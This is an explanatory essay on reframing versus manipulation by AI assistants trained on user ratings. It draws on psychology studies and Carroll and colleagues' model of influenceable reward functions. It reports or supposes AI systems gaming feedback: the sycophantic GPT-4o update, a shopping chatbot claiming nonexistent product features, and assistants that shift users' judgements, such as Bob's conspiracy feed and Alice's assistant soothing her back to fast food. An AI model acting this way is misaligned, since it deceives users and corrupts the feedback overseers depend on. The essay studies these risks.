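# Helpful reframing and manipulation: when may an AI assistant change how people judge past events?

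## Past events, later judgements and the reward for changing them

A retrospective judgement, which psychologists also call a retrospective appraisal, is how a person evaluates a past event, choice or service when asked about it later. These judgements can change over time, so a job loss may seem like a disaster in the first week and a lucky escape two years later, sometimes mostly because of a conversation. Therapists and coaches start such conversations on purpose, and their clients often benefit.

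AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT, can now change how people judge past events, as therapists do. Unlike therapists, they are trained partly on scores from users. If that training rewards high scores, it rewards an assistant when users think well of its past advice. Users may think well of the advice because it was good, or because the assistant has since talked them into a kinder view, which may be just what they needed.

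### Event, memory, judgement and rating

It helps to distinguish what happened, what the person remembers, what they make of it, and the rating they report. Colombo, Serino and colleagues (2021), in *The Moderating Role of Emotion Regulation*, measured most of these separately. They asked undergraduates at a Spanish university to report one significant bad event, such as losing a wallet on the bus, as soon as possible after it happened. Each student described the event in writing and rated how unpleasant it was from 0 to 100. A week later, and again a month later, the researchers asked the students, without warning, to describe the event as they now remembered it, fill in a questionnaire on how clear and detailed the memory was, and rate the unpleasantness again. Subtracting the first rating from the later one showed how much the student's judgement had changed.

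A student who lost a wallet on a bus may later forget which bus it was and still think the day was awful, or remember every detail and no longer mind. The wallet is gone in either case. Memory and judgement can influence each other, but a change in one doesn't prove a change in the other.

Even a description of an event written on the same day comes from the person it happened to, and Colombo and colleagues themselves warn that it may be biased. Finding out what happened usually takes independent evidence, such as a receipt or a contract.

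A rating also conveys less than the judgement behind it. Someone may think the advice was good, they were unlucky, and they should have read the brochure, but the developer who collects the ratings sees only a number. The person may be in a hurry, feel awkward about marking down an assistant that was polite to them, or rate the advice by how they feel about the outcome.

### Reframing and cognitive reappraisal

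Reframing means offering another way to see an event that changes what it means to the person, while the event stays as it was. Psychologists use the term cognitive reappraisal for changing one's interpretation of a situation in order to change the feeling it causes. They often use the two terms almost interchangeably, but one person can offer a reframing to another, whereas reappraisal takes place in the person whose feeling changes. The two often occur together in conversation, and *Intra- and interpersonal emotion regulation and adjustment symptoms in couples* uses the term co-reappraisal for changing what a situation means while talking it over with someone.

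The idea goes back to the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who argued that stress comes less from an event than from how the person interprets it. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people after a breakup. Andy thinks it was his fault and feels guilty, while Betty thinks her partner treated her unfairly and feels angry. A sympathetic listener would talk to both about responsibility, but would guide them in opposite directions. Andy needs to hear that a relationship takes steady effort from two people, and Betty might come to see the breakup as an occasion to reflect on her own part. A cognitive behavioural therapist, whose method rests on the same theory, would do something similar with more training and structure.

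A student who has just failed an exam can go over and over why she did so badly, which psychologists call rumination. Without changing her mark, a study coach can steer her instead towards thinking about how to prepare better for the next exam, which *Inhibition of negative content* gives as the typical thought of someone who reappraises.

These definitions don't guarantee that reframing leaves the person happier or better informed, and a skilled salesman can use it too. According to *Regulation of positive and negative emotion*, experimenters have used reappraisal to strengthen bad feelings as well as to soften them, and to weaken good ones.

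Helen Uusberg, James Gross and other psychologists have proposed that feelings come from comparing how we see a situation with how we want things to be. On this view, a reframing can change either how we see the situation, which is called reconstrual, or our goals, which is called repurposing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Electrocortical Effects of Repurposing and Reconstrual on the Regulation of Disgust*, give the example of red spots on someone's hand. "The marks are fading and the skin is healing" is a reconstrual, while "They are tattoos of the islands a traveller has conquered" is a repurposing, because healthy skin is no longer the standard. In their experiment, both kinds of description made unpleasant pictures less disgusting.

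Language models can already write this sort of reframing fairly well. Zhan and colleagues collected posts from Reddit forums where people ask for support with anxiety, anger, parenting and the pandemic, and had models reply to them using instructions that psychologists had drafted. Clinical psychologists rated these replies higher than ones people had written without such instructions, even when the model was small. But nobody asked the people who wrote the posts whether they felt better or saw their situation more accurately.

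### How an assistant learns from ratings

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes in three steps. First, people give feedback on conversations, for instance by picking the better of two. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would score a conversation. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its conversations get the highest predicted scores possible.

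A common assumption about the first step is that people choose according to how much each conversation is worth to them, with some noise. The probability that a person prefers conversation *s* to conversation *s′* is then σ(β(R(s) − R(s′))), where R is the worth of a conversation to that person, σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely choices follow differences in worth. If the two conversations are worth the same, the person is equally likely to choose either. What the assistant learns about good and bad conversations therefore depends on what people thought when they chose.

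It therefore matters when users judge a response. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it four days later because the model had become so agreeable that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its remedy was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

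Liang and colleagues tested a remedy of that kind. They trained one version of a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model simulated the customers and judges. They then had 200 people use the two versions. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

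People at first rated the two chatbots about equally, giving 3.74 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. After they learned the facts, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers kept or returned the product, and the regret rate was 0.64 for the first chatbot and 0.23 for the second. Training on immediate ratings had taught models to claim features that products did not have.

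The researchers also ran a simulation in which the chatbot advised on online courses. The chatbot could see each course's features, such as the instructor's background and whether it offered a certificate, but the user had to ask about them. Training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction, but users got courses that suited their needs less well. Training with hindsight improved the fit.

This is a good argument for later ratings, which users give after the consequences of the assistant's help are known. Someone who has taken the course knows things about the advice that nobody could know on the day. But in the experiment, the shoppers did not talk to the chatbot between learning the outcome and giving the second rating. In training, too, the simulated outcomes did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so it was not rewarded for distorting them. An assistant that someone uses every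 day has weeks of conversation between the outcome and the rating, and rewarding it for the later rating can also reward it for using those weeks to change how the user judges its help.

### Mara's course

Mara, an invented user, takes an assistant's advice and pays 3,000 euros for a training course, then finds that she dislikes the work it prepares her for. A month later the company behind the assistant asks her to rate the advice. Before she answers, she tells the assistant how things turned out.

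Suppose three things count in her judgement of the advice. The money scores −4, the skills she picked up +1, and the clarity she gained about her career +2. Each score is weighted by how much it matters to her, and the weights add up to 1. At first she thinks mostly about the money, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Her judgement is the weighted sum, 0.6 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = −1.8, which means she would rate the advice badly now.

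The assistant might send either of two replies. In reply A it tells her, "you now know what to avoid". That is true, and it draws her attention from the money to what she learned, so her weights become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In reply B it tells her, falsely, that she can get most of the fee back. Her weights don't change, but she now rates the money at −1.

| | Money | Skills | Clarity | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
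| Before any reply | 0.6 × (−4) | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 × 2 | −1.8 |
| After reply A | 0.2 × (−4) | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 × 2 | +0.4 |
| After reply B | 0.6 × (−1) | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 × 2 | 0.0 |

In both cases Mara is still 3,000 euros down, the refund terms are unchanged, and she still dislikes the work. The true reply moved her judgement by 2.2 points and the false one by 1.8. A training process that uses only her rating would favour the true reply here because it moved her judgement further, not because it is true.

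The model of Mara's judgement is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these weights, and people do not keep three exact numbers in their heads. Which reply raises her judgement more also depends on the numbers. If money has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, her judgement is 1.5 − 5.5*w*, so reply A beats reply B only if it lowers the weight on money below about 0.27. A milder version of reply A that lowered the weight to 0.4 would leave her at −0.7. A bigger lie than reply B, that she could get the whole fee back, would take her to +0.6, above both replies. The weaker claim that a true sentence can shift a rating as much as a false one, or more, holds for any sensible choice of numbers.

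The two replies also work in different ways. Reply B is a reconstrual, since it changes Mara's picture of the facts, and someone can check it against the course provider's refund policy. If it were true, it would be useful news and would have exactly the same effect on the sum. Reply A is closer to a repurposing, since it leaves her picture of the facts alone and changes the standard she judges them by. It can't be checked in the same way, because no document states how much 3,000 euros ought to matter to Mara a month after she spent it. Political psychologists have drawn a similar line, and *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* separates framing from persuasion that works by changing beliefs.

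That makes reply B the easy case, since it is a lie about money that few people would defend. Reply A could come from a good coach. Mara may have lain awake over the fee for weeks and asked for help letting it go. Or she may have been about to complain to the provider, and an assistant that had learned that such words raise its score may have sent her the same reply an hour before she received the rating form. Which features of the situation determine whether reply A is help or manipulation?

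## How reframing changes memory and judgement of a past event

Reply A can raise Mara's later rating only if the reply still affects what she thinks when the form arrives. Many comforting remarks lose their effect by the evening. A new interpretation can last longer, because people may store it with their memory of the event and recall it the next time they think back.

### From one recall to the next

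Recalling an event means rebuilding it, and the result can differ each time. Many memory researchers explain lasting changes by reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while before it settles again. On this account, Mara's memory of the course becomes unstable when she tells the assistant about it. While it is unstable, she reads that she now knows what to avoid, and the memory settles with that thought attached. When the rating form later reminds her of the course, she remembers that thought along with the fee.

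Researchers usually place the unstable period between about ten minutes and six hours after the reminder, and wait a day before testing for a change. Much of their evidence comes from fears that rats or people learned in a laboratory. The memory of a regretted purchase is more complicated, and the person has probably gone over it many times already.

Therapists deliberately follow a similar order. In cognitive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the client revisits the worst moments of the event to find out what they meant to them, and the therapist then helps them bring in what they know now. *When the present visits the past* gives "I did not die" and "It was not my fault" as examples of new meanings. After therapy that includes this step, clients have fewer intrusive images of the event, and the images are less vivid and upsetting.

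### Finding something good in bad memories

*Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory* (Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on whether people can change their own bad memories by looking for something good in them. In the first, 102 young adults each described 12 bad memories in a few sentences and rated how each one made them feel now, from −5 to 5. One group then wrote about the good side of each memory, such as something they had learned from it. A second group wrote about the bad side, and a third about neutral facts such as the date and place. A fourth wrote nothing more and judged whether arrows pointed left or right. A week later everyone described and rated the same memories again, without any instruction to focus on the good side.

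Feelings improved most in the group that wrote about the good side. Its average improvement was 0.81 standard deviations larger than in the group that wrote about the bad side, 0.76 larger than in the neutral group and 0.64 larger than in the arrow group. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The other three groups did not differ measurably from one another.

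Two raters who did not know which group each person had been in also scored the written descriptions. The groups did not differ significantly in how much more positive the descriptions had become or in how much their content had changed. But within the group that had looked for the good side, people whose feelings improved more tended to write more positive descriptions the second time (a correlation of 0.52).

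The second experiment was larger, with 91 people in the analysis, and followed their memories for about two months. Half the participants wrote about the good side of each memory, and half only recalled it again. Both groups felt better over time, as people usually do, but the group that wrote about the good side improved more, by 0.50 standard deviations after a week and 0.53 after two months. This time the raters also found that this group's descriptions had become more positive than the comparison group's (0.48 after a week and 0.43 after two months) and had changed more in content (0.70 and 0.64).

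Speer and colleagues then traced where the details in the later descriptions came from. After two months, the average description was made up as follows.

| Source of the details | Looked for the good side | Simply recalled |
|---|---|---|
| First description | 64.7% | 78.4% |
| What they wrote about the good side | 10.5% | not reported |
| New positive details | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| New negative details | 10.7% | 8.8% |

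Both groups gave about four details per memory and kept most of the original details. If Mara's memory changed in the same way, she would still mention the fee a few weeks later, and her story would be about the same length but would also include what she had learned.

The third experiment tested whether reconsolidation explains the change. Seventy-two people called 32 bad memories to mind. Later, they looked for something good in half of them and only recalled the other half. One group did this ten minutes after first recalling the memories and rated them again a day later. A second group also waited ten minutes but rated the memories again an hour later. A third group did this a day after first recalling the memories and rated them again a day after that.

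Only the group with both the ten-minute gap and the day's wait felt better about the memories they had reframed than about those they had only recalled. That advantage was 0.74 standard deviations larger than in the group tested after an hour, and 0.66 larger than in the group reminded a day early. Speer and colleagues argue that all three groups would have improved if people had merely been remembering their last thoughts about each event.

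This is weaker evidence for reconsolidation than it looks. The overall test of whether reframing worked differently in the three groups was not significant (p = 0.18), and one of the two follow-up comparisons only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.048). The group reminded a day early also saw a phrase naming each memory while they looked for its good side, so they probably recalled the event then too. Earlier studies found that reinterpreting a bad memory relieves people within half an hour, so it's odd that the group tested after an hour showed no benefit. The two-month result in the second experiment doesn't depend on reconsolidation, though. Reframing may also work by building a second, more positive memory that comes to mind more easily than the first, and Mara's rating would rise in either case.

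In the fourth experiment, 32 people recalled memories in a brain scanner on two consecutive days. They again felt better about the memories they had reframed, by 0.91 standard deviations after a day and 0.76 after two months, although only 18 came back for the two-month session. The more their feelings about a reframed memory had improved, the more the pattern of activity changed between the two days in the hippocampus, which is central to remembering events, and in the ventral striatum, which responds to reward. The researchers had expected the same in a region of the prefrontal cortex but did not find it.

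These effects come from people who could do what the researchers asked. The last three experiments excluded a total of 15 participants who had difficulty finding anything positive. People who had trouble feeling pleasure changed their memories less, and Speer and colleagues expect traumatic memories to be harder to change. In a separate group, receiving money after the reminder improved people's mood about as much as reinterpreting the event did, but changed their memories less.

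The pattern is less regular outside the laboratory. On the day of the bad event, Colombo and colleagues also asked their students how hard they were trying to see it differently. A month later, students who had hardly tried tended to remember the most intense events as worse than they had first rated them, while those who had tried hard tended to remember them as less bad. No such difference appeared after a week. Nobody told the students whether to reappraise, so those who did may have differed in other ways, for instance by having more friends to talk to.

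### Whether people still remember the facts

Speer and colleagues could count details but not check their accuracy, because the events had happened before the experiments, with no researcher present. To find out whether a technique damages memory for facts, researchers need to stage the event themselves.

*The dilemma of trauma-focused therapy* (Ganslmeier, Kunze and colleagues, 2022) used a staged event to test imagery rescripting. In this therapy the client imagines a traumatic event again and changes how it goes, for example by fighting off the attacker. Courts and expert witnesses often assume that such therapy spoils a witness's memory, so lawyers often advise victims to postpone it until the trial is over.

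The researchers put 100 healthy students through a mock job interview with two unfriendly judges, who also made them count backwards from 1310 in steps of 13 and sing a children's song. Two days later, half the students spent about 16 minutes rescripting the worst moment and took home a recording of the session to play three times. The other half sat outside the room for 15 minutes. The researchers expected the rescripting group to make more mistakes.

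The students who had rescripted the interview did not remember it less accurately afterwards. A week later, they recalled an average of 40.3 correct details, up from 34.0 before the session, while the comparison group went from 33.0 to 34.0. Both groups made about three mistakes each time. The students also answered 33 questions of the kind that police ask, such as what colour the judges' tops were. The two groups did equally well on these after a week and after three months, though both had forgotten some of the answers by then.

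The gain in correct details may have come from the recording, on which students heard themselves go back over the interview, or from talking about it for 15 minutes. An embarrassing interview is also much milder than a trauma, and patients usually have several sessions, sometimes years after the event. So the experiment doesn't show that rescripting improves memory. But it is evidence against the idea that changing the meaning of an event regularly damages memory for the facts, and two earlier studies that used distressing films also found no damage.

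Memory for facts can also change a great deal without any therapy. One month and again two years after veterans returned from Operation Desert Storm, researchers asked them whether they had experienced events such as sniper fire. According to *Memory Distortion for Traumatic Events*, 88% changed at least one answer, mostly from no to yes.

Ganslmeier and colleagues suggest that rescripting is fairly safe because patients know they are imagining and largely write the new version themselves. They cite research in which people made fewer errors when they came up with the imagined content themselves. The people who acquired false memories in other experiments had instead imagined events they were supposed to have lived through. This procedure, described in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, adds an event instead of reinterpreting one.

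An assistant that supplies the interpretation itself falls somewhere between these cases. The participants in Speer and colleagues' experiments also found their own positive meanings, so neither set of results applies directly to an interpretation the assistant provides. Speer and colleagues point out that people can absorb new information into a memory even when that information is wrong, so Mara might store the false refund in reply B in the same way as the true remark in reply A.

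### Why people may not notice the change

To notice that her judgement has changed, Mara has to remember her earlier one, unless she wrote it down. People remember past feelings partly by working out what they must have felt, based on how they see the event now. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, the more their view of the event has changed, the less accurately they remember how they felt.

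Soon after Ross Perot withdrew from the 1992 American presidential race, the psychologist Linda Levine asked his supporters how they felt. Perot later re-entered the race, and Levine asked the supporters to recall their earlier feelings. According to the summary in *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions* (Patihis and Herrera, 2024), their memories of those feelings had shifted in line with their current opinion of him. Levine and her colleagues found the same for people's memories of how happy, angry or surprised they had been when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson.

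A change in goals can have the same effect. According to *Remembering past emotions*, people feel good about events that served their goals and bad about events that got in the way, and what they remember feeling depends on how important the goal seems now. A repurposing such as reply A could therefore make Mara remember her first reaction as milder than it was. If money no longer matters much to her, she may find it hard to believe that she lay awake over it.

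Perot's supporters changed their minds on their own, so Levine could not rule out other causes. Patihis and Herrera changed people's views deliberately. They asked one group of online participants for recent examples of their mother showing warmth, competence, generosity and other good qualities, and a second group for recent examples of her lacking them. The prompts contained no false suggestions. Participants then rated their mother from 1 to 5 and described how happy with her they remembered being as children.

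Ratings of the mother averaged 4.11 in the first group, 2.87 in the second, and 3.67 among people who received no prompts. Remembered childhood happiness differed much less, by about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the difference had disappeared four weeks later. In a second experiment, participants had answered the same questions eight weeks before the prompts, and the prompts had no significant effect on remembered childhood feelings. Patihis and Herrera think the earlier answers may have anchored the later ones. The effect may also just be small.

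So a few minutes of selecting true examples can shift a present judgement quite far, while the memory of earlier feelings follows only partway, if at all. The consequence for Mara can be put as a sum. Let J₀ be her first judgement, J₁ her current one, and *k* the share of the change that has leaked into her memory of the first. She then remembers her first judgement as

J₀ + *k*(J₁ − J₀),

and the change she notices is (1 − *k*)(J₁ − J₀). Reply A moved her from −1.8 to +0.4, a change of 2.2. If *k* is 0, she remembers the −1.8 correctly and notices the whole change. If *k* is 0.5, she remembers having been at −0.7 and notices half of it. If *k* is 1, she thinks she has always felt this way. Nobody has measured *k* for a case like hers, and the experiment on mothers suggests that one short exercise would keep it low. Even if she notices the whole change, she may put it down to time passing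 and not to a sentence she read in a chat.

This sum relies on memories of a feeling moving towards the present feeling, which they don't always do. Patihis and Herrera describe two experiments in which students learned that they had done well in an exam and then recalled how anxious they had been beforehand. In one, they remembered more anxiety than students who had heard nothing about their results. In the other, they remembered less anxiety than they had reported.

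### Remembering the past as worse than it was

People who expect to have improved can make the opposite mistake and see a change that never happened. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who had signed up for a study-skills course. All the students rated their study skills, and then some took the course while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to recall their original ratings as accurately as possible.

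Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they really had, while students on the waiting list made no consistent error. The course takers also reported more improvement and expected better marks, but their marks were no better. Months later, they remembered their marks from that term as higher than they had been.

Suppose a student rates her skills at 5 out of 10 both before and after a course. If she remembers the first rating as a 3, she will sincerely report an improvement of 2 points and may recommend the course to her friends. The sum above can't describe her case, because her judgement has not changed and the sum therefore gives a remembered rating of 5 whatever *k* is. Ross later proposed that people work out their past by starting from how they are now and asking whether they are likely to have changed. Someone who has spent weeks on a course will usually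 assume they have changed.

Therapy creates the same expectation. Martin Safer and David Keuler (2002) found that people who had been through psychotherapy tended to remember their distress before therapy as worse than they had reported at the time. *Memory accuracy and the ability to recall psychological distress and behavior* (2018), a dissertation with only 20 participants, reports a similar result. The clients may well have improved, but their memories would exaggerate the improvement.

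People tend to overestimate how bad they felt in the past even without treatment, so belief in the therapy may not be the cause. Conway and Ross's waiting-list group is a useful comparison because it shows what students remembered without taking the course.

### Changed standards

Mara can also change her judgement without misremembering anything. Researchers who study quality of life in illness call one such change "response shift". Someone with a chronic illness may rate their life as highly as they did before the diagnosis, even though they can do less. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who set out the standard account in 1999, define response shift as a change in what a person's rating of their own life means, which happens when the person changes their internal standards, priorities or idea of a good life.

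Each of these could happen to Mara. If a friend loses 40,000 euros in a failed business, a loss of 3,000 may seem more like −2 than −4. With her original weights, that would raise her judgement from −1.8 to −0.6. Reply A changes her priorities by lowering the weight she gives to money. She might also come to see good advice as advice she learns from, whether or not it works out, and then she would be rating something different from what she rated in the first week.

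Response shift isn't necessarily a mistake. A person who can no longer run and now cares more about their garden may have rated their life accurately both before and after the change. But response shift makes ratings from different dates hard to compare, so researchers sometimes use the then-test, in which patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment, by their current standards. If a patient rated their health at 6 before treatment and now thinks it was a 4, the researchers can attribute the difference to a change in standards.

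But a patient who wrongly remembers having been worse would give the same answer. Conway and Ross avoided some of this ambiguity by asking students to recall their original answers, which could be checked against the record. A course might have taught the students that good studying is harder than they thought, but that alone would not explain why they misremembered their earlier answers.

### Sincere ratings

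A rating can therefore rise with no change in the outcome, and the person giving it can be sincere. Good therapy often aims to change how people see events that can't be undone. A grief counsellor can't bring back the client's husband, but if the client comes to remember him with more warmth than pain, her high rating of the counsellor is fair. The students on the study-skills course were just as sincere, but the course had brought them no measurable benefit.

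A developer can't separate these cases by asking people to be honest or by removing ratings that look fake. Conway and Ross could tell that their course had failed because they had kept the students' first answers and could look up their marks. A developer who collects only a later rating has no earlier answer or independent record to compare it with.

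## Why an assistant scored on later ratings gains from changing the judge

Like the developer, the training process has only Mara's later rating to work from. If the rating tends to go up after a certain kind of reply, training makes that kind of reply more common, whatever raised the rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model can be used to calculate how much an AI system gains by changing the person who judges it, and how that gain depends on when the judging happens.

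### A person whose reward function can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores each step, and the AI's task is to choose actions that maximize the total score. This works well for a chess program, because nothing it does on the board can change what counts as winning.

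When the reward represents a person's judgement, the AI's actions can also change how it is scored. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything in the person that affects how they evaluate something, including beliefs, preferences and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another. An action now moves both the world from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ and the person from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, with probability T(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ).

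In Mara's case, the state of the world *s* includes the 3,000 euros and the refund terms, while θ includes the weight she gives to money and her beliefs about a refund. Both replies change θ but not *s*.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available method for learning preferences would produce if applied to that person then. Such methods don't cleanly separate what people want from what they believe or how they feel that day, so a person's false beliefs affect their reward function. A designer who managed to separate out beliefs could score every step as the person would with correct beliefs. Reply B would then score zero, because a correctly informed Mara knows the fee is gone, while Reply A would still get its 2.2 points.

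An objective creates an incentive for influence when every best way of pursuing it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. The AI doesn't need to intend this. An assistant may produce reply A by chance among thousands of other replies, and training then makes it more common because it scored well.

### Real-time reward and final reward

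Once θ can change, a designer has to choose which version of the person scores each step. Write R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θ) for the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step *t*, and let *H* be the number of steps. The real-time objective scores each step by the judgement the person holds at that step:

U = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θₜ), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

The final-reward objective scores the whole course of events by the judgement the person holds at the end:

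U = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θ_H), summed over the same steps.

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues think that some recommender systems come close to using real-time reward, since they count clicks as people make them. The argument for final reward is that people often understand things better afterwards. A patient who cursed her physiotherapist in week one may be grateful in week ten, and most people would trust her later judgment. The same argument supports asking Mara a month later.

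An assistant trained only on later ratings comes close to the final-reward objective, because one judgement at the end covers what went before. The match is loose because Mara's form covers the advice, not every message since. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, and flattery or an air of authority in the reply can sway them. They also list RLHF under an objective that looks only one step ahead, and say that all such comparisons rest on simplifications. But Mara's assistant has a month to sway her, far longer than the minute a rater might spend on a single reply.

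Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out uninfluenced, and the AI chooses three times. While uninfluenced, he scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. Conspiracy content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at 100 and inaction at −100. If the AI then does nothing for a step, he becomes uninfluenced again.

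| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, under either objective | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Constant influence, real-time reward | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Constant influence, final reward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, influence yields −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1) over *H* steps. Inaction yields 10*H*, so influence yields more once *H* is above about 2.2. This agrees with Carroll and colleagues, who find influence worthwhile from the third step. Under final reward, influence yields 100*H*, which is more than inaction yields from the first step.

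The two totals for constant influence differ by 200, and the whole difference comes from step 1, which Bob objected to when it happened. Under final reward his objection does not count, because the scores come only from his later judgment, after he has changed his mind.

Under real-time reward, changing the judge can raise only the scores of later steps, while under final reward it can also raise the scores of steps already taken. Suppose Mara was hopeful on the day she bought the course and would have scored the advice at +2. Under real-time reward, that score stands whatever the assistant tells her a month later. Under final reward, the advice scores −1.8 if the assistant stays silent, 0.0 after reply B and +0.4 after reply A.

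Good advice also raises the final reward. If the assistant had recommended a course that suited Mara, she might have ended up at +2 without any comforting. But a point from better advice counts the same as a point from a kinder view of bad advice, and by the time Mara comes back with her complaint, it is too late to give better advice.

A person whose judgment an assistant has changed can be sincerely satisfied with the result. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing people's worries about their health worked better than reminding them of their good intentions. Alice goes back to fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome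 when she first asked for help.

### Objections to the arithmetic

The result for Bob depends on the numbers, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who defends real-time reward might say that if the scores are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and that if he had truly hated the idea he would have scored it much lower than −100. If his first score is −*P* instead, influence earns 200 − *P* over three steps and inaction earns 30, so the assistant scores higher by leaving him alone only if *P* is above 170. Over a year of daily steps, *P* would have to be above 32,750.

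So Bob would have to exaggerate his objection in proportion to how long the AI will be around. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the uninfluenced Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, the influenced Bob may do the same, and each could keep exaggerating to outdo the other without end. Under final reward, the size of *P* makes no difference. Even if Bob would score the first conspiracy video at minus a million, the AI would still gain by showing it, because his ratings are collected only after he has changed his mind.

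It's also doubtful whether scores from different cognitive states belong on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, but inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. The second state is like a generous mood in which everything gets 20 extra points. In either state the person would rather the AI left them alone. Over three steps inaction earns 15, but an AI that follows real-time reward influences the person twice and then stops, which earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues take this as evidence against real-time reward, because the AI goes against a wish the person holds in both states.

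With the same numbers, the final-reward formula favors an odder plan, which is to do nothing for two steps and influence the person at the last one, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. So if a good mood raises all scores, the assistant gains by putting the person in a good mood just before the rating.

The designer can't avoid the choice by treating θ as part of the world and using one reward function for everything, an option Carroll and colleagues considered. The designer would still have to specify which θ to score a step by when θ changes during that step. Using the θ in force at the time is the same as real-time reward. Otherwise, the question remains open.

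Waiting longer before judging can expose bad influence, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets the next click but leaves the reader disillusioned, so a recommender learns to avoid such headlines if its designers count clicks over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer periods. It is also why later ratings did so well in the shopping experiment.

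But a longer period also gives influence more time to raise scores. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and no way back after the switch. If the best long-run average score per step is higher after the switch than without it, then real-time reward always favours influence over a long enough period, because any score lost in changing someone is lost only once, while the higher scores continue.

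### Bob the conspiracy theorist and Diana on the couch

What the AI does to Bob is easy to condemn, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the reward functions may not contain enough information to define an objective that forbids it without also forbidding something good. They use another example to explain why.

Diana is tired. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100. In that state, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it.

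These numbers are the same as Bob's. Each example has two cognitive states and two actions, the actions move the person between the states in the same way, and the scores match. Without the names and the story, a reader could not tell the examples apart.

Any objective that chooses actions from this structure alone favours the same behaviour in both cases, because the structure is the same. If it favours the trainer nudging Diana off the couch, it also favours the AI showing Bob conspiracy videos.

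Yet many people judge the two cases differently. Suppose the uninfluenced Bob is the right judge of what happens to him, and the energised Diana is the right judge of what happens to her. The objective is then wrong about one of them, whichever behaviour it favours. So even if each case has a correct answer, an AI can't always find it from the rewards and transitions. Carroll and colleagues call this unidentifiability.

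The supposition about Diana can be challenged, since perhaps she had a hard day and the trainer should respect her wish for some peace. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection, and their table of results lists the nudge as hard to assess and inaction as roughly acceptable, so they don't claim that the trainer is right. A reader who thinks neither the trainer nor the conspiracy feed should intervene won't find this pair of examples convincing. But one pair of cases with the same numbers and opposite verdicts is enough for the argument, and therapy provides many such pairs. For example, a client who dreads talking about a car accident may hate the first session and be glad of it later.

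Another possible objection is that the examples leave out too much, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument partly relies on these omissions. The scores don't reflect that the conspiracy theories are false, or whether Diana hired the trainer precisely because she gives up when she is tired. If the model included everything relevant, Bob's and Diana's cases would no longer look alike. They answer that in practice it would be very hard to list everything relevant and get people to express it as rewards. They think it quite plausible that a method for learning rewards would return the same or nearly the same numbers for two cases that people judge in opposite ways.

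Their model also has no direct way to record what someone thinks of the change itself. Bob can score conspiracy videos, but he can't give a separate score to becoming the sort of person who likes them. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limits of their work and suggest that letting people score such changes might help capture whether an influence is legitimate.

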